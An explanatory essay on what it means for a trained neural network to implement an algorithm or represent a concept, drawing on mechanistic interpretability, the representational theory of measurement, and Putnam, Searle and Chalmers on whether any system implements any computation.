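# When a trained neural network implements an algorithm or represents a concept

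## What is claimed when a network is said to implement an algorithm or represent a concept

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well, but it doesn't provide an explanation of how the resulting program works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by examining a trained network's internal computations. Researchers in the field tend to claim that a network implements a certain algorithm, contains a circuit for a certain behaviour, or represents a certain concept along a direction. Each of these claims attributes to the network some structure that nobody can simply read off the list of weights.

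Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that one way to think about networks is that they "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms". Most of the field talks this way, which is harmless for everyday purposes. But it is unclear what has to be true of a network before the word "implement" applies, or whether one network might implement several different algorithms equally well.

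### Inside a network

The simplest networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a non-linear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the results on. A unit that computes one of these results is a neuron, and the result is its activation. The vector of all activations at one layer is the network's hidden state at that layer. Language models split text into small pieces called tokens and compute a separate hidden state for every token position at every layer.

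A toy network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, is small enough to follow by hand. It computes logical AND: two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the output should be positive only when both are 1. The hidden state has two activations:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

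The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8. For the input (1, 1) it is about 0.08, which counts as "true", and for the other three inputs it is negative.

Neither neuron holds x1 by itself, since both mix the two inputs, but the combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 on every input, up to rounding. The vector (0.94, 0.34) is a direction in the space of hidden states, and measuring how far a hidden state extends along it recovers x1. In a language model the hidden state may have thousands of activations, and nobody knows in advance which directions are worth examining. Researchers often find them with a probe. They collect hidden states, label each with some property of the input, and train a small model to predict the label from the hidden state. In this example, a linear regression would find the direction (0.94, 0.34). A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. The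 network may never use it, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, stresses repeatedly.

To find out what an activation does, researchers intervene on it by overwriting its value partway through the computation and letting the rest run as usual. On the input (0, 1), the toy network computes h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94 and outputs −1.2, which means "false". Overwriting h1 with 1.34 and leaving h2 unchanged raises the output to 0.48, which means "true".

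Causal models give interventions a precise definition. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. The toy network is a causal model whose variables are neurons. The formula "V3 = V1 AND V2" is also a causal model, with true-or-false variables. Expressing a network and an algorithm in this same format lets us ask whether they match.

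### Three kinds of attribution

Claims that a network implements an algorithm are the most ambitious kind. They are about the steps the network takes to get from input to output, such as adding numbers by a particular procedure or sorting a list before checking it.

A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph, the diagram of which components feed into which. Its nodes may be, for example, attention heads, which move information between token positions in a language model. A standard test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) report that earlier studies of this task found one circuit shared by the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and another shared by Pythia models of all sizes.

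The remaining kind of claim is that a network represents a concept, such as refusal. Researchers average a model's hidden states over prompts it refuses, then subtract the average over matched prompts it answers. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. How far a new hidden state extends along this direction measures the model's tendency to refuse, and adding or removing the direction strongly changes how often it refuses.

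All of these claims have two parts, a high-level description and a mapping from network states to it. For an algorithm, the description is a causal model with a few meaningful variables. The mapping has to specify which activations correspond to each variable, and which activation values correspond to each value of that variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this mapping precisely and calls it an alignment. An alignment sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the leftovers. Each group except the leftovers gets a function from its activations to the values of its variable. For a concept, the description can be as simple as a single variable, such as "refusal", and the mapping is the measurement along the direction, perhaps with a threshold. For a circuit, the description is a diagram of roles ("this part copies a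 name to the output"), and the mapping assigns a component to each role. Circuit claims vary a lot in how much they describe, and some only name a small set of components that reproduces the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues write that whether a model implements an algorithm "is always relative to a specific alignment". People usually leave out this mapping when they say that a model implements an algorithm. Without a mapping, the claim can't be tested, because nothing connects "V1 is true" to any fact about neurons.

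Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which starts from the network's components and looks for their roles, from concept-based work, which starts from roles and looks for components to fill them. Both lead to the same form of claim, that a component has a particular role, but they tend to produce different mistakes. Someone who starts with a candidate algorithm may never think of the right one, and someone who starts with components has to invent a meaning for each.

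### Hierarchical equality

One task comes up often in this literature because it is small but still has structure. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and "false" otherwise. For example, (A, A) and (B, B) get "true", as do (A, B) and (C, D), but (A, B) and (C, C) get "false".

Psychologists have long used such problems to test for abstract thought, because solving them requires recognising a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can solve them, but pigeons have not. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that some researchers argued neural networks could never generalise properly on such tasks. Networks have in fact done well, and the three-layer network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained in 2023 answered perfectly, even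 on objects absent from its training data.

If each object is just a 0 or a 1, the obvious algorithm is a circuit of three logic gates. (This is a circuit in the electronic sense, and here it plays the part of the high-level description.) The gate XNOR outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they are not:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 whether the second does, and C is the answer.

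Geiger, Harding and Icard also constructed a small network by hand that carries this out. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). At most one of the first two neurons is positive, so their sum is d1, the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The other two neurons likewise sum to d2, the size of the difference between x3 and x4. The second layer and the output neuron then compute |d1 − d2| − 0.99·(d1 + d2), with ReLU turning any negative result into zero. When both pairs match, this is 0. When both pairs differ by 1, it is 0 − 1.98, which ReLU makes 0. When one pair differs by 1 and the other matches, it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The output is zero for "true" and slightly positive for "false".

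The mapping from this network to the gates looks like this:

| Variable | Neurons | Takes the value 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | the four inputs, one each | the input is 1 |
| B1 | first and second neurons of layer one | the two activations are equal |
| B2 | third and fourth neurons of layer one | the two activations are equal |
| C | the output neuron | the output is zero or less |
| none | all four neurons of layer two | – |

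For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first layer's values are (1, 0, 0, 0), which the mapping translates to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. The network's output is 0.01, which translates to C = 0, the same result as in the gate circuit. The two also agree under an intervention. Setting B1 to 1 in the gate circuit changes C to 1. The matching change in the network is to make the first two neurons equal, for example by setting both to zero. The output then falls to zero, which also translates to C = 1.

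A lookup table could give the same outputs as the gate circuit without comparing anything. Four inputs of 0 or 1 give sixteen possible cases, so a program could store the sixteen answers and fetch the right one. No test of its answers on those cases could distinguish it from the circuit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues considered two other algorithms. One works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The other carries the identity of the first object forward and does all the comparing at the end. Both solve the task perfectly for any number of kinds of object. A trained network's good performance on new objects is evidence against a table of memorised cases, but it does not distinguish between the gate circuit and these two algorithms.

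The same is true of larger models. Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count and look for duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96 per cent. Their behaviour could still differ in the last few per cent, so this case is slightly weaker than the sixteen-row table, where the agreement is exact. The models did differ internally. Sun and Toneva scored how hard it is to tell two groups of models apart by their hidden states, where a score near zero means it is easy. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

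### Existence and uniqueness

An attribution can fail because no suitable mapping exists, meaning that no way of grouping the network's activations and reading values off them makes the network behave as the description requires. Most tests in the field address whether such a mapping exists by searching for one and reporting how well the best one does.

Even when a good mapping exists, it may not be unique, and other mappings may lead to different descriptions of the network. Some of these differences are harmless. In the hand-built network, for example, B1 and B2 could stand for "differs" instead of "matches". The first two gates would then be described as XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs are unequal. The description of the last gate would stay the same, because two flipped values are equal exactly when the originals were. These two descriptions of the network differ only in their labels.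 A second mapping that did just as well on the same test but described the network as a lookup table would be a rival account. A claim that an attribution is unique therefore has to specify which changes to the description don't count as differences.

Several attributions can remain viable for two different reasons. One is that the available evidence underdetermines the choice, though further evidence could settle it. Suppose an experimenter tries all sixteen inputs on a sealed device and gets the right answer each time. The gate circuit fits these results, but so does a circuit that makes the wrong comparisons, A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, because on inputs of 0 and 1 both circuits output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. If the device also accepts shapes, the experimenter can try (triangle, square, triangle, pentagon). A1 differs from A2 and A3 differs from A4, so the right answer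 is "true". The crosswise circuit outputs "false", because A1 matches A3 but A2 differs from A4.

Suppose instead that a device counts as implementing an algorithm whenever the two give the same output on every possible input. If the sixteen inputs are the only possible ones, the gate circuit and the lookup table match the device equally well, so it is indeterminate which of them the device implements. More data cannot settle the question, because this criterion considers only outputs. A stricter criterion might, such as one that also requires the effects of interventions to match.

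When researchers disagree about what a brain implements or represents, it is hard to tell whether they lack data or a clear criterion, because neuroscientists can record from only some neurons and manipulate even fewer. Missing data is much less likely to explain a dispute about an artificial network. Researchers can read and overwrite any activation as often as they like, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that the only limit is how much computation the tools require. If two attributions still fit the evidence equally well after such tests, the doubt is about the criterion for choosing between them.

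No one can run a large language model on every possible text, and Barez and colleagues warn that even careful reverse engineering rests on finite evidence, which several competing explanations may fit. They add that a direction which steers refusal may be only one of many structures in the model that are involved in refusal. Some of this doubt comes from limited evidence, and more experiments will reduce it. But the survey also lists as an open problem whether mechanistic explanations "admit objective ground truth" at all, and experiments on large models are a poor way to find out, because some test always remains untried. The hand-built network has only thirteen neurons, including its input neurons, and sixteen possible inputs. A researcher can test every input and every exchange of activations between inputs in an afternoon. If a criterion based on those tests still leaves a question open,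 more tests of the same kinds cannot settle it.

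## Homomorphism and uniqueness in the theory of measurement

Existence and uniqueness are also the two basic problems in measuring anything with numbers. We can assign the same rod the number 2 (in metres) or 6.56 (in feet), and either number is useful only because facts about numbers match facts about rods. The representational theory of measurement is the mathematical study of when such a match is possible and how much freedom it leaves in choosing the numbers. Its standard work is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971–1990).

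The theory came out of a dispute over whether psychologists could measure sensations. Physicists justified the measurement of length and weight by the fact that objects combine, as when two rods laid end to end act as one longer rod. As Luce and Suppes recount in *Representational Measurement Theory*, the physicist and philosopher Norman Campbell took this to be the only possible basis for measurement. He concluded that psychologists couldn't measure sensations, since nobody can lay two sensations of loudness end to end. The theory's founders agreed that numbers need a basis in facts that experiments can check, but they proved that other facts, such as comparisons of differences, can also provide one.

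### Objects, relations and numbers

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, start from a set of things with one or more relations among them. The set and its relations form an empirical structure if the things are identifiable entities, such as weights, persons or sounds, and a numerical structure if they are real numbers. For example, a collection of rods with the relation "at least as long as" is an empirical structure, and the positive numbers with the relation ≥ are a numerical one.

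A homomorphism from a structure of objects to a structure of numbers is a function f that gives every object a number, so that a relation holds among objects exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their numbers. For rods, f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b. Two rods of the same length therefore get the same number. If no two objects share a number, the homomorphism is also an isomorphism.

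One of Suppes and Zinnes's examples maps one set of numbers to another. The first structure is 1, 3, 5 and 7 with the relation "less than or equal to", and the second is 20, 4, 1 and −5 with the relation "greater than or equal to". The function that sends 1 to 20, 3 to 4, 5 to 1 and 7 to −5 is an isomorphism. It changes the spacing and reverses the order, but neither matters because each structure contains only one relation, and the function maps the first relation exactly onto the second.

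A representation theorem establishes that at least one homomorphism exists if the objects satisfy certain conditions. A uniqueness theorem specifies which changes, called admissible transformations, turn one homomorphism into another.

### Three rods

Suppose there are three rods, a, b and c. We can compare rods side by side, and we can lay them end to end, which Luce and Suppes write as a ∘ b. An assignment of lengths has to use positive numbers and satisfy two conditions:

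- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

We find that b is longer than a, and that a and b laid end to end exactly match c. The lengths (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 5) and (1, 10, 11) for (a, b, c) all fit these facts. Each assignment is a homomorphism, so a homomorphism exists but is not unique. The assignments differ by more than the choice of unit, because b is twice as long as a in the first and only one and a half times as long in the second.

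We still need a way to compare b with repetitions of a. Suppose we cut a copy of a and find that a and its copy laid end to end match b. Then f(b) must be 2·f(a) and f(c) must be 3·f(a), so we can choose only the number for a. If a is 1 inch long, the lengths are 1, 2 and 3 in inches and 2.54, 5.08 and 7.62 in centimetres. Adding 1 to every length in inches gives 2, 3 and 4, which fails because 2 + 3 is not 4. Squaring the lengths gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the rods in the right order but fails because 1 + 4 is not 9.

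The same holds for rods that are not whole multiples of each other, as long as we can make as many copies as we like. Let f and g be two assignments that satisfy the conditions, and lay m copies of b alongside n copies of a. If the row of b's is longer, then m·f(b) is greater than n·f(a), so f(b)/f(a) is greater than n/m, and so is g(b)/g(a) for the same reason. If the row of b's is not longer, neither ratio is greater than n/m. The two ratios therefore exceed exactly the same fractions, so they are equal. Since this is true for every rod b, f is g multiplied by a constant, which is a change of unit.

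For a homomorphism to exist, the rods must meet several conditions that Luce and Suppes list, some of which anyone can test. The order and grouping in which we lay rods end to end must make no difference. If one rod is at least as long as another, it must still be so after we extend both by the same rod. A rod extended by its own copy must be longer than before. Two other conditions are harder to test directly. Enough copies of any rod, however short, must reach at least as far as any other rod, and whenever one rod is longer than another, some rod must be short enough to fit within the gap. Any collection that meets all these conditions has a homomorphism to the positive numbers.

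Length is unique up to a change of unit only after we have chosen addition to represent laying rods end to end. We could instead choose multiplication and assign the three rods 2, 4 and 8, which works just as well because 2 × 4 = 8. Suppes and Zinnes therefore state uniqueness only for homomorphisms that "use the same numerical relations".

### Scale types and meaningful statements

Other kinds of measurement leave more freedom or less. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by their admissible transformations, and later separated off a fifth, the absolute scale:

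| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | the Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number and add any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | length, mass |
| Absolute | none | counting |

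An interval scale leaves two numbers to choose, the unit and the zero point, while an ordinal scale leaves infinitely many. Luce and Suppes report that Narens and Alper proved in the 1980s that, for scales that cover all the real numbers and meet some further conditions, no type lies between these two.

Scale types matter because they determine which numerical statements describe the objects and which only reflect our choice of numbers. A statement is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation. "Stendhal weighed 150", an example from Suppes and Zinnes, is not meaningful because it is true in some units and false in others. "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" is meaningful. So is "rod a is longer than rod c", even though it is false, because it is false in every unit.

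An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, and 140 is not twice 86. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The rise from 30 °C to 60 °C is twice the rise from 0 °C to 15 °C, and in Fahrenheit these rises are 54 and 27 degrees.

Comparing means can also mislead. Luce and Suppes compare two groups of three observations on an ordinal scale, with values 1, 4 and 5 in one group and 2, 3 and 6 in the other. The second group has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. But on an ordinal scale we may replace the values 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 2.1, 5, 6 and 6.1, which are in the same order. The first group then has the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. Comparing medians avoids this problem, and the first group has the higher median both times.

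*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying this framework to the evaluation of AI systems. The objects would be whole systems, and a typical relation would be "at least as capable as". A leaderboard then gives an ordinal scale, since it shows that one model beats another but not by how much, whereas training time and energy use are on ratio scales. Perrier concedes that even an ordinal scale of capability may not exist, because one model may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so that neither is at least as capable as the other overall. The proposal is a research programme rather than a finished theory, but adopting it would require people to say what a ten-point difference on a benchmark means.

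### Hidden states as the things measured

Measurement theory can also be applied inside a network. Dresner (2010), in *Measurement-Theoretic Representation and Computation-Theoretic Realization*, proposed that we understand the physical realization of a computation as measurement theorists understand representation by numbers. A device would then compute something in much the same sense that a rod is two metres long. In both cases a mapping preserves structure, and we can reasonably ask which other mappings would also preserve it.

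Computations often involve things other than numbers, such as truth values or lists of symbols. This is no obstacle. Green, Morgan and Cheong (2020), in *Observement as Universal Measurement*, show that the definitions work equally well if the target of the mapping consists of strings or graphs. For trained networks, the parts can be filled in like this:

| | Length | A concept along a direction | An algorithm |
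|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | rods | hidden states at one layer | states of the whole network |
| Relations | "at least as long as", laying end to end | comparisons between hidden states that affect later layers | which state leads to which, with and without interventions |
| Target | positive numbers with ≥ and + | numbers with some of their relations | the algorithm's causal model |
| Homomorphism | length in metres | how far a hidden state extends along the direction | the alignment |

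The condition for implementing an algorithm has the same form as the one for measuring rods. Measuring two rods laid end to end must give the same length as measuring each rod and adding the results. Running the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the first two neurons are (1, 0) when the first pair of inputs is (1, 0), and (0, 1) when it is (0, 1). Both states translate to B1 = 0, "the pair does not match". The translation is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism, because it maps different network states to the same value in the algorithm.

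Uniqueness is harder to apply. Swapping "matches" for "differs" in that network changes two of the algorithm's gates as well as the mapping, so it is strictly closer to measuring length with multiplication instead of addition than to relabelling a nominal scale. A uniqueness theorem that treats the two descriptions as one algorithm would therefore have to allow changes to the target as well as to the mapping.

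Categories defined by thresholds can fail to be unique in a way that relabelling can't fix. Green and colleagues describe two systems that sort people into short, medium and tall, one with thresholds at 150 and 183 cm and the other at 155 and 178 cm. People of 152 cm and 165 cm are both "medium" in the first system, but only the taller one is "medium" in the second. No rule can therefore translate the first system's labels into the second's, even though both respect the order of heights. The same thing happens if two researchers measure refusal along the same direction but choose different thresholds for when a model "represents the request as one to refuse". They agree about the measurement but classify requests between the two thresholds differently, and the order of the hidden states gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

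Adding two hidden states number by number is the counterpart of laying rods end to end only if the sum functions in later layers as a combination of two quantities. This needs to be tested, because the addition is always possible, even when this condition fails.

### An illustration with open brackets

This invented case shows how scale types would apply to a direction. A language model is reading computer code. At one layer, the hidden state's value along a certain direction rises with the number of unclosed brackets. A researcher says that the model "represents the number of open brackets". How much of what we know about numbers does this claim include?

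In the code itself, four open brackets are twice as many as two. A probe trained on the correct counts will reproduce this ratio because the researcher supplied the counts as labels. What the network represents depends on which relations among these values affect its later computation.

Suppose later layers use the direction only to find which of two positions in the code is more deeply nested. The mapping then has to preserve only the relation "deeper than", so any strictly increasing function is admissible and the attribution is ordinal. Suppose instead that later layers compare changes in depth, for example to find the line where the nesting changed most, and treat each additional bracket as an equal step. The mapping then has to preserve comparisons of differences as well, which allows only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, so the attribution is interval.

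Here are three ways to assign numbers to hidden states with one, two and four open brackets:

| Statement | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 9 | 1, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third state is deeper than the second | true | true | true |
| The second gap is twice the first gap | true | true | false |
| The third value is twice the second | true | false | false |

If the attribution is ordinal, all three assignments are allowed, and only the first statement is meaningful. If it is interval, the last assignment is ruled out, and the second statement also becomes meaningful. "Twice as many" is not meaningful in either case. To make it meaningful, later layers would need to treat zero as special, for instance by allowing the program to end only when no brackets are open. The assignment would then have to give zero open brackets the number 0, which turns the interval scale into a ratio scale.

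The assumption of equal steps is important. If the network only ranks the gaps by size, the values 1, 2 and 5 preserve the ranking as well as 1, 2 and 4 do, yet changing the unit and zero point cannot turn one assignment into the other. Luce and Suppes warn that for a finite set of objects, the set of homomorphisms for comparisons of differences generally has no simple description. This warning applies to a code model because it processes only a finite number of nesting levels.

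An experimenter could distinguish between these attributions by changing the values at two positions in the code. The experimenter would first increase both values along the direction by the same amount. If the output doesn't change, later layers may be using only differences, or only the order. The experimenter would then move one value closer to the other without passing it. This should change the output in at least some cases if later layers use differences, but never if they use only the order.

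An intervention like this changes the object being measured, whereas an admissible transformation changes only the numbers assigned to it. Luce and Suppes illustrate the difference with a cube that is 4 yards on each side. Converting to feet multiplies the number for its side by three, to 12, and leaves the cube unchanged. Enlarging the cube to 12 yards also multiplies the number by three, but produces a different cube. Similarly, a researcher can double all the values on paper without changing the network, but doubling the hidden state's actual extent along the direction may change the model's next output. However, if a change to the objects preserves every relation among them, measuring the changed objects gives another valid homomorphism for the original ones, so shifting activations can be evidence about the scale.

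Even a well-supported interval attribution does not show whether this direction is unique, or whether others would work as well.

### Limits of the theory

Many philosophers regard the representational theory as a poor account of what people do when they measure. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) calls the view that measuring is constructing homomorphisms "overly restrictive", since it leaves out accuracy, error and calibration. Tal separates an instrument's reading from the conclusion that someone draws from it. For example, someone who infers a room's temperature from the height of a mercury column relies on assumptions about mercury and glass. Similarly, someone who reads the value along a direction in a network and concludes that "three brackets are open" relies on assumptions, such as that a direction found in one programming language works in another.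 Rizza (2025) replies that recent critics, including Tal, have detached measurement theory from the scientific work that motivated it.

Another complaint is that some researchers skip the theory's conditions altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts Joel Michell's argument that psychologists who score traits like intelligence have not seriously tested whether those traits are quantities. The same complaint would apply to a researcher who fits a linear probe to bracket counts and reports that the model represents a number. The fit is evidence that the counts can be recovered, but the researcher chose the linear form.

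Real objects also satisfy the conditions only approximately. In a long row of rods, each longer than the last by less than anyone can see, every rod looks as long as its neighbour, but the first and last look different. So "looks as long as" can't correspond to equality of numbers. Measurement theorists have dealt with this by adding a threshold, so that a counts as longer than b exactly when f(a) > f(b) + 1. Luce and Suppes admit that constructing a full interval scale from such comparisons requires very complicated conditions.

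Neural networks involve hardly any measurement error, because anyone can read an activation to its last digit. But a network may agree with the algorithm in only 97 per cent of cases, and then, by the definition, there is no homomorphism. One can relax the definition to accept a near miss. Giunti (2017) does this in *What is a Physical Realization of a Computational System?* by letting a real device satisfy a description to a degree. Relaxing the definition can weaken uniqueness, because every mapping that passed the strict test still passes the relaxed one, and others may pass too.

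Giunti also has a more basic objection. A structure-preserving mapping connects two mathematical systems, so using one to explain how a physical object computes "merely shifts the problem" to how the object realizes the first of these systems. We would still need to know what makes a piece of silicon an instance of a set of equations. This is a serious problem for a general theory of physical computation, but much less so for interpretability, because a trained network is already a mathematical object, and people who disagree about its algorithm agree about its exact weights and equations.

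The choice of relations is the hardest problem to avoid. Suppes and Zinnes point out that any empirical structure with finitely many objects, or with as many as there are whole numbers, is isomorphic to some numerical structure. We can number the objects in any order and then define a relation that holds between two numbers exactly when the original relation holds between their objects. For example, we could number the rods a, b and c as 2, 3 and 1, and declare that 1 is "greater" than 3 and 3 is "greater" than 2, but this perfect match would be useless. Suppes and Zinnes therefore require simple and familiar numerical relations, though they admit that an exact account of which ones qualify is "unfortunately somewhat elusive".

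If relations can be chosen after the fact, it is as easy to find a homomorphism for a computation as for a measurement. Matthews and Dresner, in *Measurement and Computational Skepticism*, argue that the best-known sceptical arguments about computation would apply equally to numerical measurement. In the bracket illustration, the relations came from what later layers respond to, which experiments can check, but someone still has to decide which responses count. An ordering may be enough if only the model's next token counts, but if any change in any later activation counts, the hidden states may stand in far more relations than a count of brackets can capture.

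## Arguments that any system implements any computation

The simplest view of implementation, which philosophers call the simple mapping account, is that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves structure. Such mappings are very easy to find. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organization of a person if we sort the water's states in a suitable way. Hilary Putnam gave a proof of such a claim for a rock in 1988, and John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him.

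Both were attacking the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, it also runs that one, so either rocks have minds or running the right program isn't enough to have one. The problem also affects more ordinary claims. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that computer scientists work hard to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, which would be pointless if a rock already implemented both. And if every network implemented every algorithm, we would learn nothing about a trained network by identifying an algorithm it implements.

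### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's proof concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. His example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. It has no inputs or outputs. The proof needs these premises:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
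2. We may group any of its physical states together and count the group as one state.
3. A system implements an automaton during some period if, under some grouping, its states follow one another as the automaton's rule requires.

Suppose we watch the rock for four minutes and call its states in those minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4. In the same four steps the automaton runs A, B, A, B. We define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4":

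| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B |

Every time the rock is in A, it goes next into B, and every time it is in B, except the last, it goes next into A. By premise 3, it implements the automaton. The same argument works for any automaton. For one that cycles through three states and runs A, B, C, A, we would define A as "s1 or s4", B as s2 and C as s3. Premise 1 ensures that these definitions never conflict. In the first example, if s2 and s3 were the same state, it would have to count as both B and A.

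Searle made the same kind of argument about a wall. He said that it implements WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A computer running WordStar passes through a series of states, and so do the wall's molecules, so we can pair the two series step by step. Whenever the program returns to an earlier state, such as waiting for a key press, we join the matching states of the wall with "or", so that any of them counts as that program state. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996, for machines whose memory registers may occupy different parts of the wall at different times. Searle concluded that observers assign computation to physical objects, and that it isn't a feature of the objects themselves.

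Real programs have inputs and outputs, and Putnam accepted that we can't choose what counts as a key press as freely as we choose what counts as an inner state. He therefore made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that any system with the same input-output behavior as such an automaton also implements it. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) shows what this would still imply by comparing two automata. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other goes through a long computation to determine whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, any system that implements the first also implements the second.

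This weaker claim is the one that threatens interpretability. If it were true, any network that solves the hierarchical equality task would implement the gate circuit, the lookup table and every other correct method at once, so there would be no point in examining the network's internals.

### What would have happened otherwise

Most critics reject premise 3, although Shagrir notes that Paul Schweizer still defends the simple mapping account. Chalmers mainly objects that Putnam's mapping describes only a single run. If a lorry had driven past in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state that is not on our list. Putnam did argue that a rock in A must go into B, but his argument relies on knowing everything that will act on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers replies that we may not use this information, because a real implementation has to make the transition reliably.

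The mapping also leaves out any states that the run doesn't reach. Suppose the automaton has two other states, C and D, which alternate. The rock was never in a state that we called C, so nothing about it corresponds to the rule "C leads to D". Chalmers requires each of the automaton's transitions to hold counterfactually, meaning that if the system were in C, it would go into D.

He then found a way around his own requirement. Let a clock be any part of a system that steps reliably through a series of states, whatever happens around it, and let a dial be any part that stays where someone sets it. Many ordinary objects contain both, and even a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. We can then define the automaton's states like this:

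| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The dial is at 1, so the system runs A, B, A, B. If the dial were at 2, the system would run C, D, C, D, as the automaton requires. Every counterfactual is true as long as the clock never stops.

Chalmers replies that this works only because automata without inputs are trivial. Their states form unbranching sequences, and a clock can imitate any such sequence. When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on the input it receives, whereas a clock goes on to the same next state regardless. But if the system also records every input, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can then label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. All the counterfactuals hold under this labeling,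 so the lazy machine implements the prime tester, provided it has a dial and a memory for inputs. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

Neural networks often have something like an input memory. If a wide hidden layer has a different activation vector for every input, we can label each vector with any value that we can calculate from the input. The small hand-built network for hierarchical equality doesn't allow this, because its first layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). No grouping of these activations can recover the first object, which rules out an algorithm where this layer carries the first object's identity forward and everything is compared at the end.

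Other philosophers doubt that unrealized possibilities should matter at all. Tim Maudlin raised the case, which Chalmers discusses, of blocking a connection that a brain isn't currently using. Everything that actually happens in the brain stays the same, but some counterfactuals become false, so the brain no longer implements the same automaton. It seems odd that this could change what the person is experiencing. Mark Bishop also rejects the appeal to counterfactuals in his reply to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count*. This worry is mainly about consciousness, and it has much less force against claims about how a network solves a task. There, an experimenter can find out what would have happened by running another input or overwriting an activation.

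### States with separate parts

Chalmers proposed the combinatorial state automaton to deal with input memories. Its state is a list of components, such as the squares of a tape or the cells of a grid, and its rule determines each component's next value from the current values of all the components. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rule holds for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

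A counter with four positions shows why the regions have to be separate. The counter steps through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then starts again. We could label these positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 and treat the two digits as separate components, like two switches. But no part of the counter holds the first digit, and both digits only describe the counter's position. Chalmers proves that if we may read each component off the state of the whole system in any way we like, a system that implements an automaton without parts also implements the corresponding automaton with parts. The earlier arguments would then apply to automata with parts as well.

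When a system must have separate parts, giving each part an input memory is no longer enough. Suppose there are three parts, each with its own record of past inputs. Each part's next state depends only on its own record, but the automaton's rule usually requires it to depend on the other two parts as well. So if we replace one part's record with one from a different history, the other parts don't respond as they should. The only way to fix this without building the real mechanism is for every part to copy all three records at every step. Each record then triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. No physical system could do this, but it remains logically possible. That troubled Chalmers, who suggested also requiring that one uniform mechanism underlie each transition, though he didn't work out what "uniform" would mean.

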